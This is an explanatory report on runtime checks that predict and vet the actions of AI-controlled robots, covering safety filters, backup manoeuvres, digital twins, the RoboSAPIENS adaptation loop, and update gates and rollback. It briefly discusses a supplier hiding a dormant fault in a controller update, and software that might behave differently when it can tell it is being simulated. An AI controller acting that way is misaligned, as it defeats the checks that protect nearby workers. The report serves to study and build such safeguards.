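# Predicting and Checking an AI-Controlled Robot's Actions Before It Moves

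## What it means to check a robot's action before it happens

A robot works in a loop. Its sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, its controller chooses an action, and its motors carry the action out, which changes what the sensors measure next. The controller, also called a policy, is software, and today it is often a trained neural network. A runtime check adds a component, called a safety filter, between the controller and the motors. The filter predicts what would happen if the motors carried out the proposed action, and lets the action through only if the prediction satisfies a set of safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance from people. Otherwise, the filter alters the action or replaces it with a backup manoeuvre, which is a simple action, usually braking to a stop, that reliably ends in a safe state.

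The idea predates today's robots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, places the filter between the main controller and the machine. The filter is designed separately from the controller, so one team can work on performance while another works on safety. This separation is useful because methods for verifying a new kind of controller have historically arrived years or even decades after the controller itself.

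### Why designers cannot specify a learned controller in advance

Traditionally, engineers do all the work of making a machine safe before it leaves the factory. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) says that classical machinery standards assume designers have fully specified the machine's behaviour, can list its possible faults, and need to validate it only once. Negri, who heads the robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, argues that none of these assumptions holds for learned systems in fleets of a million or more robots.

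One reason is that many learned controllers choose their actions partly at random. A diffusion policy, a leading design, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. Different random numbers give a different chunk for the same camera image. Vision-language-action models, the large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, often behave the same way. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that one observation and one instruction yield a distribution of possible chunks, some much better than others.

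Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, measured how much random sampling affects a policy's success. They ran one policy on 24 simulated household tasks with 30 fixed scenes each, repeating every scene 16 times and changing only the random seed. The policy completed the task in 64.3% of the scenes on the first run, and in 77.4% on at least one of the sixteen runs. So in at least 13% of the scenes, the policy both failed and succeeded. The failures were uncompleted tasks, such as setting up a mug or turning off a tap, rather than accidents. The randomness often did not change the outcome. When the researchers tried 16 sampled actions at each of 48 recorded moments, only 6 moments led to a mixture of success and failure. But a tester does not know beforehand which moments those are, and a passed test covers only one random sample.

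Fixing the random seed would make the outputs repeatable, but it would not show what the network does for every image a camera might deliver. Reading the program does not help either, because the network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Barak Or (2026) notes in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review of how to authorise the actions of such systems, that a model's reasoning may spread across internal representations that are difficult to inspect or formally verify.

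A robot's software can change after it has been validated. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a method that adds a small learned corrector to a vision-language-action model and trains it on the robot itself. With at most ten minutes of data collection, successes on four fast-moving tasks rose from 50 to 116 out of 120 trials, but a controller validated before this training is no longer the one running afterward. The robot's surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. Negri's hazard analysis includes a warehouse where new lighting cuts the perception system's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, although no component breaks and no alarm goes off.

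### A robot in a warehouse aisle

Or's review works through a mobile robot that has to reach a pallet. Its controller proposes to drive down the aisle at 1.2 m/s. To judge that proposal a filter needs only school mechanics. The distance the robot must have in front of it is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay between sensing and braking, $a$ the braking deceleration and $d_{\text{margin}}$ some spare distance. With a delay of 0.25 s the robot covers 0.30 m before the brakes act. At 1.6 m/s² the braking itself takes another 0.45 m. A margin of 0.2 m brings the total to 0.95 m.

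Now something blocks part of the sensors' view, and the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor. This is less than the required 0.95 m, so the filter must reject the movement, however confident the controller is and however useful the movement is for the task. The robot would still stop 5 cm short of an obstacle at 0.8 m if everything went to plan, but the margin is there in case something goes wrong.

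Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company working on this problem, so readers may discount the review's conclusion that the field lacks a common, independent layer for authorising physical actions. The stopping-distance calculation does not depend on that conclusion.

### The parts of a check

This small calculation contains every part of a more elaborate check. The *estimate of the present state* consists of the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, minus an allowance for measurement error. The *prediction model* is the assumption that the robot holds its speed during the delay and then slows at a constant rate. The prediction is only as accurate as that assumption. If a heavy load or a dusty floor cut the braking to 1.0 m/s², the robot would need 1.22 m to stop, and a filter still using 1.6 m/s² would accept actions it should reject.

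The *safety constraint* in the aisle is that the robot never comes within 0.2 m of an obstacle. Designers can set stricter constraints. In Negri's analysis, a warehouse robot can move at no more than 1.0 m/s within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre. If the obstacle 0.8 m away were a worker, a speed of 1.2 m/s would break this rule whether or not the robot could stop in time.

The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead in time the check looks. Here it must be at least one second, to cover the 0.25 s delay and 0.75 s of braking. A filter that looked only 0.1 s ahead would predict that the robot would advance 12 cm and still be well clear of the obstacle, so it would keep accepting actions until it was too late to brake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that checking only the next state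 is not enough because machines have inertia. Gao and colleagues make the same point about a robot that is inside its permitted area but moving too fast to stay there.

A *decision rule* uses the prediction to determine what happens to the proposed action. The simplest rule accepts or refuses it. A filter may also change the action as little as possible. In the aisle, that would mean slowing the robot to about 1.04 m/s, at which it needs just under 0.8 m. Other rules choose among several proposed actions or call a person.

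The last component is the *backup manoeuvre*, which the robot carries out if the check rejects the proposed action. Braking suits a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and cutting the power to an arm may make it drop its load. For a group of fast fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest circles that do not intersect, which the aircraft can fly until a human steps in. The check has to cover the backup as well as the proposed action, because the argument for safety, which control theorists have turned into a proof, depends on the robot never taking a step that leaves it without a verified backup.

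### False acceptance and false refusal

A check can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* lets an unsafe action through, and a *false refusal* blocks a safe one. False acceptances are easy to eliminate if false refusals are ignored. Mehmood and colleagues observe that a filter which rejects every new command meets their formal definition of a correct one. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of safety for systems that plan with learned predictions, asks evaluators to report false alarms and task success alongside safety margins. Negri similarly treats a robot that stops for a misclassified object as a hazard in its own right, because a fleet that cannot move cannot do its job.

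To measure both errors, Or's review proposes two rates, the share of invalid actions that the filter interrupts and the share of valid actions that it interrupts needlessly. The review also separately counts interventions that arrive before the robot is physically committed, because a correct verdict that comes too late can't prevent the action. Timing is an obstacle for some candidate judges. When Hsieh and colleagues had general-purpose language models choose between two proposed chunks, the median decision took 27.7 s with GPT-5 and 7.4 s with GPT-6 Astra. The models were judging which chunk would better complete a task, not which was safer, but the delay would be the same. In 7.4 s the warehouse robot would travel almost nine metres.

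### The stale map and the silent failure

The most troublesome false acceptances happen when the filter calculates correctly from a wrong state. Suppose someone has left a pallet 0.8 m in front of the robot, but the robot's map, last updated before then, shows 2 m of free floor. The filter requires 0.95 m, so it accepts the action. It repeats the check as the robot advances, and first refuses when the map shows less than 0.95 m remaining. That point is 1.05 m down the aisle, 0.25 m past the near face of the pallet, so the robot would hit the pallet before the filter refused.

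The other safeguards in Or's version of the story also let the action through. A screen for harmful instructions does not block a request to move to a pallet, and the low-level motor controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid input. None of them tests whether the evidence about the world is good enough to act on. In Or's terms, the result is a *silent failure*: the system authorises an action that is invalid in the true state of the world, or that the evidence was insufficient to justify. The software keeps running, with no crash or error message, until the robot hits something. The definition is wider than false acceptance, because it also covers a robot that relies on a stale map to drive down an aisle that happens to be empty.

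One remedy is to treat the clearance as uncertain and accept an action only if the constraint holds for every state that the evidence allows. In the aisle, this means subtracting an error allowance that grows as the map ages. Once the allowance exceeds 1.05 m, the same filter with the same map refuses the action. Safety then depends on the allowance being large enough, and small errors can use it up quickly. In one of Negri's scenarios, workers move a stack of pallets that the robot was using as a landmark, its estimate of its own position drifts by more than 0.2 m, and nothing triggers a correction. That error alone would use up the whole margin in Or's example. In another of Negri's scenarios, a control system designed for 20 robots serves 50, and its delay climbs from 22 to 180 ms with no individual part at fault. At 2 m/s, the top speed in that analysis, a robot travels about 0.3 m during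 the extra delay.

*Towards Safe World Models* warns that a second check can repeat the planner's mistake if it uses the same corrupted camera stream or map. Checking timestamps is easy and catches old data, but it doesn't catch a current image of the wrong thing. To address these problems, Negri proposes a supervisor that monitors the sensors' health and runs its own look-ahead prediction. As of March 2026, this was still a proposal, and the first pilot, with ten robots, had not been scheduled.

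### Predicting the machine and predicting the controller

The warehouse calculation predicts where the robot will stop using only its speed and braking, so the result is the same whether the speed command came from a neural network, a person with a joystick or a random number generator. A filter that predicts only the robot's motion needs the proposed action and a model of the robot, but no information from inside the controller.

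Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex architecture checks each command before the machine executes it. At each step the controller proposes one command, and separate planning software extends it into a sequence that ends in a permanently safe state. A decision module then simulates the sequence. If every predicted state is acceptable, the module stores the sequence and executes its first command. If not, or if the simulation takes too long, it continues with the sequence it stored earlier. In a simulation of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks, the networks alone caused a collision. With the check in place, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart. The scheme requires an accurate model of the machine, so worn brakes would undermine it. It still works if the networks sample randomly or their software is updated, because it requires no assumptions about them.

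Such a filter can override the controller unnecessarily because it looks only a short way ahead, as *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing methods. Model predictive shielding accepts the controller's action only if the backup manoeuvre would still work after one short interval, a tenth of a second or less in the paper's tests. A method called gatekeeper simulates the controller for up to several seconds and looks for the latest moment at which the backup would still work. In one simulated test, a car drove in a clear lane with another vehicle alongside, and its backup was to change to an empty lane further over. Shielding made the lane change although nothing was in the way, and left the controller in charge 67.5% of the time, against 100% for gatekeeper. In a narrow hallway with an oncoming obstacle, the figures were 55.3% and 87.5%, and only gatekeeper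 got the robot to its goal. These are averages over only five simulated trials each, but shielding intervenes more because it cannot foresee what the controller would do next and so has to assume that the backup might be needed at once.

Gatekeeper can check further ahead because the controllers in these tests were conventional ones that always gave the same command in the same state, so the simulation matched what the robot would do if the model of the world was right. A controller that draws new random numbers at every decision may choose different actions from the simulated ones. The robot then leaves the path that the filter verified, and a working backup may no longer exist. Computing actions in chunks partly solves this problem. The policy that Hsieh and colleagues used computes ten steps and executes eight before it takes in new camera images. The filter can predict those eight steps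 because their commands are already fixed, but later steps depend on images that the cameras have yet to capture.

*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) uses both kinds of prediction but keeps them separate. Its method, CAST, draws several chunks of actions from a diffusion policy, tests each one together with a braking or holding backup, and executes the chunk with the best predicted task outcome among those that pass. The safety test predicts what the robot and the hazard will do, allowing for error in both predictions. A chunk can pass and still leave the robot in a state where everything the policy would propose next is unsafe, so an extended version, CAST-V, runs the policy forward in simulation from the end of each chunk and estimates the probability that it will keep producing acceptable proposals. In simulated runs of a wheeled vehicle whose usual route was blocked,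 this raised the share that finished the task without a violation from 81% to 99%. CAST-V uses its forecast of the policy only to choose among chunks that have already passed, so an error in the forecast may make the robot fail its task but does not make a chunk that passed the safety test unsafe.

Running the controller ahead of time takes a lot of computation. Each candidate chunk needs several simulated futures, and each future needs several new samples from the policy at every later decision. With a large vision-language-action model, one decision took Hsieh and colleagues about 0.7 s, including simulator time. Eight decisions in a row would take more than five seconds, and by then the warehouse robot would have moved another six metres. A forecast learned from recorded runs takes less computation. Moroncelli and Roveda use one in a third version of their method, and Hsieh and colleagues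 trained a small network on 100 runs per task to score how likely a chunk is to end in success if the same policy continues afterwards. Both forecasts describe the controller that made the recordings, so they go out of date when that controller is updated.

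## Simulating the AI controller in a digital twin

To keep forecasts of a controller current, suppliers could deliver each piece of robot software with a simplified model of its behaviour, which a simulator runs on live data just before the robots act. *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots* (Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur, 2022) calls this runtime predictive evaluation. It is a vision paper that presents an architecture and a list of open problems but no quantitative results, and the authors were still building the framework when they published it. Support for the idea therefore comes mostly from argument, plus a little evidence from later work on drones and vehicles.

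### Two robots carrying one load

In the paper's example, two robots of different kinds carry a load together while an obstacle approaches. They have to choose the same manoeuvre in time, although they may compute at different speeds and may each run updated AI software. If a filter checked each robot separately, it could let one swerve left and the other right, because either swerve would avoid the obstacle, and the robots would drop the load. To prevent this, the check has to predict what both controllers will do.

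The paper also warns that an attacker could hide a fault in an update and keep it dormant until a chosen moment. Such a fault is hard to spot in an AI controller because a change in the controller's behaviour could equally be an improvement.

### From sensing to a joint manoeuvre

A digital twin is a simulation model of a particular machine that receives the machine's live data. Cioroaica and colleagues propose using several narrow twins, which they call specialized digital twins, instead of one complete twin. For each software component, a timing model represents when its computations run, a functional model how it interacts with other components, and a communication model the messages it exchanges. Each model leaves out everything else, so a computer can run it quickly. Engineers also choose the level of detail, from a table of inputs and outputs to a full implementation.

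The method has nine steps in three phases. The *learning* phase takes place on the robots. Their sensors gather data, the software selects the models that matter in the current situation, and the robots share the data and selected models. For a shared load, the software might select the timing models, because the robots have to turn together.

In the *prediction* phase, a simulator in the cloud runs the twins of both robots together, much faster than real time, and records how each robot would react. A component called the Safety Evaluator compares these records with a set of safety claims and goals. One claim might be that both robots start turning within a tenth of a second of each other. Only behaviour that satisfies the claims passes to the third phase, *collaborative reaction*, in which the robots adjust their behaviour and exchange information to stay synchronised. If no available configuration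 meets the goals, the controller switches to a fail-safe mode.

The cloud sends each robot a range of acceptable values rather than a single path. Each range comes with a minimum set of *safe events*, actions the robot can trigger immediately if an obstacle suddenly appears. The robot makes the final decision itself, because a plan may have become riskier since the simulation. Safe events serve the same purpose as a backup manoeuvre, but the paper lists defining them as an open challenge.

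The last element is *conformity monitoring*, which compares real behaviour with predicted behaviour. A monitor cannot inspect the internal state of a black-box component, so it records the order, type and name of the events at the component's interface, such as a command to another component to increase speed. A departure from the predicted sequence indicates a change in the software or its surroundings. Monitoring also helps the robots reuse results. When a new situation resembles one the cloud has already checked, they can start the stored reaction without waiting for another simulation.

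### A fast model of a black box

The simulation has to finish before the robots act, and large controllers are often too slow for that, so the simulator needs simplified models. Cioroaica and colleagues want engineers to derive these models from a human understanding of each component, in terms that people can explain and predict. This is reasonable for a conventional controller, whose rules engineers wrote. But when a supplier delivers a neural network as a black box, it's possible that nobody, including the supplier, has that understanding.

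In *Contract-Based Runtime Monitoring for a Smart House Digital Twin* (2024), the twin's controller closely followed the real one, but the twin's temperature predictions deviated in some scenarios. Engineers could copy this simpler system's controller, so the physics was the main source of error. With a learned controller, they would have to approximate both the controller and the physics.

Speed is a separate problem. In *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical and Statistical Model Checking*, Gunasekaran and Haverkort (2025) examined the twin of a self-driving truck using classical model checking, which explores all of a model's possible behaviours, and statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from many random runs. They found that the twin was free of deadlocks and functionally correct but did not meet its timeliness requirements.

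Using the cloud makes timing harder. In *Predictive Simulation for Building Trust Within Service-Based Ecosystems*, a paper on online services that connect to cars, Cioroaica, Daoudagh and Marchetti (2022) conclude that the simulation platform has to be on the vehicle, and that the cloud suits only cases where response time is not crucial. The best defence of the two-robot scheme is that the cloud can compute the ranges and safe events in advance, so the robots already hold them when the obstacle appears. Safety then depends on recognising when a stored result applies. A manoeuvre that was safe with a light load may be unsafe with a heavy one, and the two-robot paper sets no threshold for how similar two situations have to be.

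The check also depends on who writes the model. *Predictive Simulation within the Process of Building Trust* (2022) presents it as an advantage that the check runs only the twin, because the possibly malicious software never has to run. But the verdict then applies only to the twin, and a supplier who hides a fault in the software can leave it out of the model. *Timing Model for Predictive Simulation of Safety-critical Systems* (Cioroaica, Blanco and Rossi, 2022) observes that if the software and its model share the same fault, the prediction is still fair, because the simulation reproduces the fault. The dangerous case is when their faults differ, so the paper proposes testing the two for consistency before deployment. For a neural network, however, such tests cover only the inputs that the testers try. The scheme also requires that the software cannot tell a simulation from real operation.

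### One simulated run of a random controller

Even a perfect copy of the controller can't predict with certainty what the robots will do if the controller chooses at random. Suppose that each of the two robots goes left around the obstacle with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, independently of the other. They choose the same side 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and pull in opposite directions the other 18%. If the simulator runs the twins once and they agree, the real robots still have an 18% chance of pulling in opposite directions, because they draw new random numbers.

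Repeating the simulation helps, but it takes many repetitions to rule out rare failures. If the true probability of failure is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a thousand, the simulator needs enough successful runs that

$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05$$

which gives $n \approx 3{,}000$. If each run covers two seconds of movement, that is 100 minutes of simulated time for one decision. Cloud computers could share the work, but the result would hold only if the twin's random choices had the same probabilities as the real controller's. A twin that always chose left would report no disagreements.

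It would be simpler to have the robots carry out the exact manoeuvre that the simulator approved, instead of letting the controllers choose again. The ranges in the 2022 paper are a step in this direction, because a robot could vary its movement within its range and refuse any command outside it. The paper doesn't explain how to calculate the ranges. Checking commands against them would also make the scheme similar to the Black-Box Simplex architecture, which makes no assumptions about the controller. The twins would still help forecast whether the two controllers are likely to agree, but an error in that forecast would cause a delay rather than the loss of the load.

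Randomness also complicates conformity monitoring. Cioroaica, Daoudagh and Marchetti consider what a mismatch between a service and its twin might mean. If the simulation rejects a sequence of messages that the real service completes, the supplier may have improved the service or a hidden fault may have become active, and someone at the business has to investigate. If the simulation accepts the sequence and the real service fails, the cause may be an ordinary failure or an attack that overloads the service. Two robots holding a load can't wait for an investigation. Stopping at every mismatch will cause many false refusals if the controller samples its actions, but tolerating mismatches may let sabotage through. A monitor that records only the order, type and name of messages would also fail to distinguish a command to increase speed that asks for 0.5 m/s from one that asks for 1.2 m/s.

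### What later work built and tested

BIECO, the European research project that helped fund the 2022 paper, ran until August 2023. CORDIS's project summary, *Building Trust in Ecosystems and Ecosystem Components*, describes pilots in energy, electric mobility and finance, none of which used robots. Its figures, such as the 60 vulnerable files found among more than 350 source-code files analysed, measure security testing rather than the accuracy of predicted behaviour.

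The timing model by Cioroaica, Blanco and Rossi concerns platoons, in which vehicles follow a leader closely and exchange messages by radio. If another vehicle cuts in, the follower has to open a gap, and a correct message that arrives late can cause a crash. The model expresses timing requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must be true and when. In the worked example, a follower receives a request at 01:25:54 and has until 01:26:11. At every moment before the deadline, either the request must still be valid or the gap must be complete. The follower passes if the request is still valid at 01:26:03, but fails if, at 01:25:58, the request has lapsed and no gap is open.

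The authors developed this model with the help of 0.48 seconds of open data from a platooning trial, which is far too short to contain a 17-second manoeuvre. They did not measure how well the model predicts delays. They prefer explicit models because they consider an AI that predicts another AI too opaque for a safety argument, an objection that would also apply to learned world models.

Research on drones has focused on exchanging digital twins. Buhnova's *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) describes a procedure in which one drone meets another and requests a twin that describes the second drone's intended behaviour. The first drone scans the twin for malicious actions, then compares the second drone's actual flight with the twin. If the flight deviates, the first drone reports this to a central authority, which can lower the second drone's reputation, watch it more closely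 or restrict it.

*Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) describes a possible design for such a twin. The twin is a state machine, a diagram of possible situations and the permitted changes between them, with 23 states that include detecting an object, changing lane, keeping a distance and three strengths of braking. The safety requirements include staying at least 40 m from other drones. When one drone's behaviour departs from its twin's, the other drone avoids it, slows down or stops.

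This procedure detects a deviation only after it has begun, so safety depends on how much time remains. Two drones flying towards each other at 10 m/s each would close a 40 m gap in two seconds, and in that time the software would have to notice the deviation and the drone react. The twin also broadcasts the drone's expected positions, calculated from its location, speed, acceleration and remaining waypoints. This gives some warning, but only while the drone follows its declared route. Iqbal and colleagues presented a worked example, without flights or simulations to show how often the check succeeds.

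Detailed twins of this kind were rare. Iqbal and Buhnova (2024), in *Digital Twin Design for Autonomous Drones*, ran two literature searches that each began with more than 100 publications. Only two papers on drones and seven on other vehicles described a twin in enough detail to meet their criteria. Neither drone paper modelled how a learned controller flies. One modelled communication and computing delays for drones that serve as flying computers, and the other modelled communication between drones and ships in a port.

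*Conceptual Framework for Adaptive Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems* (Halasz and Buhnova, 2023) describes a way for road vehicles to run outside software, such as a city's program that enforces local speed limits. The program comes with its digital twin. The vehicle first runs the twin through test scenarios, then simulates it slightly ahead of real time, using a read-only copy of the vehicle's data so that the twin cannot affect the driving. Another component compares the program with its twin. The results are combined into a trust score between 0 and 1, which determines which vehicle functions the program may use.

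In Halasz and Buhnova's example, the city's program has a poor reputation score of 0.4 but scores 1.0 by passing every test. The average, 0.7, gives it access to the positioning system and speed limiter. The score rises as the program behaves as predicted, and at 0.9 it can change lanes. Then the simulation predicts that the program would hold the car in its lane when the car's own collision avoidance needs to move around an obstacle. The score drops to 0.8, the program loses access to lane changes, and the car passes the obstacle. These numbers are illustrative, and Halasz and Buhnova had not yet implemented the framework. Basing permission on an average is also risky, because good results on other measures could hide a single prediction of a collision. A safety filter like the one described earlier would block the dangerous action regardless of the program's record.

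Later drone studies did run simulations, and at least one no longer favoured explicit models. *Trust Management between Systems*, a summary by the Lasaris software research lab at Masaryk University, describes a 2025 study by Iqbal, Bangui and Rossi of drone swarms in the AirSim flight simulator. Their twins combine data on the drones' sensors and communication network, and machine-learning models use the data to estimate how well the swarm is coordinating and to label each drone as trusted or malicious. In a simulated delivery system under several kinds of attack, support vector regression, a standard statistical learning method, estimated coordination well. *TRIBES* (2026), from a different group, also uses twins to detect compromised drones in simulated swarms, with high accuracy and few false alarms. It cut the worst-case delay for the swarm to reach agreement by about a third compared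 with other decentralised methods. Both systems identify drones that have already gone wrong, which is a different task from predicting the next action of a controller that is working normally.

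## Checking changes to a robot's controller before they take effect

A robot's software can change without a supplier update. Some robots retrain a network on data they have just gathered, or switch to a new way of moving when a sensor fails. A safety filter checks one proposed action at a time, so it does not determine whether the robot should be running the new controller. That must be decided before the new controller proposes its first action.

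The EU's Horizon Europe programme is funding RoboSAPIENS, a project to build robots that can make this decision themselves. It runs for 36 months from January 2024, and Aarhus University in Denmark coordinates it. According to *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a robot that meets something its designers never considered should change its behaviour, keep or improve its performance, and stay at least as safe as before, rather than just continue with reduced functions. Larsen and colleagues think that EU machinery law, which a later section covers, is too strict about learned components in control systems, and they want to show that engineers can sometimes supply the necessary safety evidence.

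### The loop and its extra step

The RoboSAPIENS project builds on a loop that IBM researchers described in 2003 for computer systems that manage themselves. A manager program runs alongside the robot's ordinary control software and repeatedly monitors the robot's data for anomalies, analyses what has changed, plans an adaptation and executes it. These four steps share a knowledge base, and the loop is called MAPE-K after the initials. In MAPE-K, a plan goes straight to the robot. RoboSAPIENS adds a step called *Legitimate* between planning and execution, which turns MAPE-K into MAPLE-K.

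The Legitimate step tests whether the robot could still do its job safely after the planned change, under stated assumptions. It runs experiments in a digital twin and can also run them on the robot itself. If the plan fails the test, the planner has to produce another, or the robot adopts a default safe plan, which serves the same purpose as a backup manoeuvre.

Baxter, van Acker and colleagues explain in *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software* why planning and testing should be separate. A neural network is useful for planning because it may find a response to a situation that nobody foresaw, but it cannot always ensure that the response meets the safety requirements. They therefore rule out using one for the Legitimate step, which tests the plan. Another loop may adapt the planner while the robot is in service, but nothing may adapt the Legitimate step.

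RoboSAPIENS has another safeguard next to the robot's control software, the *Trustworthiness Checker*, and everything the loop sends to the robot must pass through it. This is partly because the loop sometimes needs to experiment before it has a plan to test. A ship whose handling has changed may have to sail a zigzag to collect data, which is safe only with enough clear water around it. The assumptions behind an approved plan may also be wrong or no longer hold. Baxter and colleagues allow the steps to run in parallel, so a new anomaly can appear while the loop is still dealing with the old one. According to the project's report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the checker tests the assumptions dynamically, at the robot's controls.

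The checker also has to establish that the Legitimate step worked, which Larsen and colleagues call a fundamental problem. They suggest that the checker could use its own partial observations of the loop, historical data, models, and certificates that come with the plan. A reviewer objected that both checks use the same sensors. In the published version, Larsen and colleagues concede the point and put the word "guarantee" in quotation marks, because wrong sensor data will produce a wrong picture of the world. In the warehouse example, both checks would approve a drive into the pallet if they both relied on the stale map.

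### Four use cases and few measurements

Baxter and colleagues tried the loop on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled research robot that navigates with a laser scanner. They blocked part of the scanner's view. The loop used recent scans to estimate which directions were blocked, then planned the shortest series of turns that would let the robot scan them. The robot navigated successfully, though more slowly, in many scenarios with heavy blockage. Baxter and colleagues do not report the number of runs or collisions.

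Tests on the physical robot also revealed two problems that the simulation had missed. Noise in the scans looked like brief blockages and made the robot spin needlessly. The scanner's driver software departed from its specification, which made a blocked direction hard to tell from one with nothing in range. The spinning only wastes time, but a robot that mistakes a blocked direction for open floor could hit something. A Legitimate step that tested plans in the same simulation would miss both problems.

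The project has four industrial use cases, including these three. If an arm that dismantles laptops at the Danish Technological Institute can't remove a screw, the loop would simulate a different tool or force before the arm tries it. PAL Robotics, a Spanish company, is supplying a fleet of wheeled robots, and the loop reschedules their routes and tasks when a robot becomes unavailable or someone blocks an exit. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) is contributing its research ship *Gunnerus*. Shipbuilders lengthened the ship by five metres in 2018, so a model that was accurate for the original hull no longer fits. The loop retrains the model that predicts the ship's motion and installs the new version only if it predicts better.

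At the Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg, Germany, a robot arm works beside people without a fence. The institute's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry* describes a combination of two protective modes from ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for collaborative robots. One makes the robot's speed depend on its distance from people, and the other limits how hard it may touch them. The arm moves fast when nobody is near. When someone approaches, it slows to the highest speed acceptable for the body part it could touch.

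The trade magazine All About Industries reported in December 2025 that a camera system tracks the person as a three-dimensional skeleton and distinguishes hands, upper arms and head. The robot arm slows near a hand until a collision would not be painful, and slows much more near the head. The system also checks whether the robot arm could trap a body part against a fixed structure, because an impact cannot push a trapped hand away.

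Larsen and colleagues planned for the MAPLE-K loop to handle larger changes in this cell. If a worker abruptly changes direction, the loop replans the robot's movements and simulates the new plan under worst-case conditions. The plan takes effect only if it adds no health risk and the Trustworthiness Checker confirms that it meets the applicable standards and laws. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second, so the speed rule has to protect the worker while the simulation runs. None of the three accounts reports the simulation time, the robot's speeds, the contact forces or the tracker's error rate.

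*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a different factory robot, which slowed to 70% of its nominal speed near people. The safety analysis covered hands, arms and torso but not the head or face. To stay below the threshold for the head, the robot would have had to slow to about 43% of nominal speed. Contact energy grows with the square of speed, so a contact at 43% has less than 40% of the energy of one at 70%.

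The RoboSAPIENS teams' published numbers mostly concern their engineering tools. Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*, asked 16 practitioners from the four use cases to try a language-model tool that helps engineers list uncertainties during design. The practitioners rated its usefulness at 3.75 out of 5 on average, which doesn't measure how safely the robots adapt. *UAMTERS* (2026) describes a way to judge the tests that support the Legitimate step by planting faults in the software and measuring how well the tests detect them. The project's work plan, which NTNU has published, schedules integrating the checkers with the loop for the final twelve months, all in 2026. None of these publications reports how often the Legitimate step approves an unsafe change or blocks a safe one.

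### Versions, gates and rollback

Measurements exist for a simpler design, though only in simulation. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) apply software release practices to a robot that keeps learning. A fixed planner calls skill modules, which are neural networks that the system retrains. Each retrained module gets a version number, and the old version stays in a registry. A gate determines whether the new version may replace the old one, a rollback rule can restore the old one, and fixed rules check each action.

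The gate runs the current version and the candidate through 30 new test episodes each. It promotes the candidate only if the candidate's average reward, the simulator's score for progress on the task, is no more than 10% below the current version's. To test the gate, Qin and colleagues deliberately damaged twelve candidates across four training runs of a task in which two arms insert a peg into a hole. The gate rejected all twelve, which they point out was nearly guaranteed because they had chosen damage that lowered the reward by at least 16%. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, ranging from none in two of the runs to half in another. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a network worse.

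The rollback rule installs every candidate and restores the previous version if the reward falls more than 15% below its recent median. It caught nine of the twelve damaged versions and raised no false alarms. It missed the other three, all in one run, where the reward fell by less than 15%. Even when rollback works, the robot has already run the damaged version. A gate avoids this, so Qin and colleagues recommend using the gate first and rollback as a backup.

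Both mechanisms measure how well the robot does its task, not how safely, so a new version that finishes sooner by swinging the arm past someone's face could pass. Counting accidents in the same test would not help much. Even if none of the 30 episodes had an accident, that would show with 95% confidence only that accidents happen in fewer than about one episode in ten.

The gate should also test the whole system rather than one module alone. In the peg task, four networks, each trained to do the whole task by itself, took turns on a fixed timetable. One network would insert the peg, and the next would often lose it. Of the episodes in which the arms inserted the peg, only 2.3% ended with it still in place, compared with 73.4% for a single network with the same total training. The rate rose sharply when the researchers evaluated the same trained networks but let whichever one had succeeded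 keep control. A retrained skill could likewise pass its own test and then fail when it starts from the positions in which other skills leave the robot.

To test the rules that check each action, Qin and colleagues injected unsafe commands into 50 episodes of each of six tasks, with and without the rules. The rules removed 98% to 100% of the safety violations on the five single-arm tasks, but they removed 34.9% on the two-arm task because they monitored only one arm.

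The robot completed no task with the rules on. That alone proves little, because without the rules it succeeded only at the two-arm task, and only in 2% of episodes. Stronger evidence that the rules interfered is that one of them replaced the entire action with zeros on 75% to 100% of steps. This rule was meant to keep the arm out of a forbidden zone, but the researchers had placed the zone in the middle of the workspace, and the software widened it by 8 cm on every side. Most of the violations disappeared because the robot was barely moving. Qin and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should report completed tasks alongside violations, and that engineers should first test a filter on a movement they know to be good.

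The rule labelled as a force limit checked the size of the commanded movement, not force. It multiplied that size by 15 and compared the result with a limit of 20, which the configuration file gave in newtons. A separate speed rule had already capped the movement at 1.5 in the simulator's units, so the force rule affected only commands between 1.33 and 1.5 and acted as a slightly stricter speed limit. An arm pressing slowly but hard on someone's hand would have passed. Qin and colleagues found the problem by reading the code, since it was not visible in the violation counts.

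### Which checks survive an update

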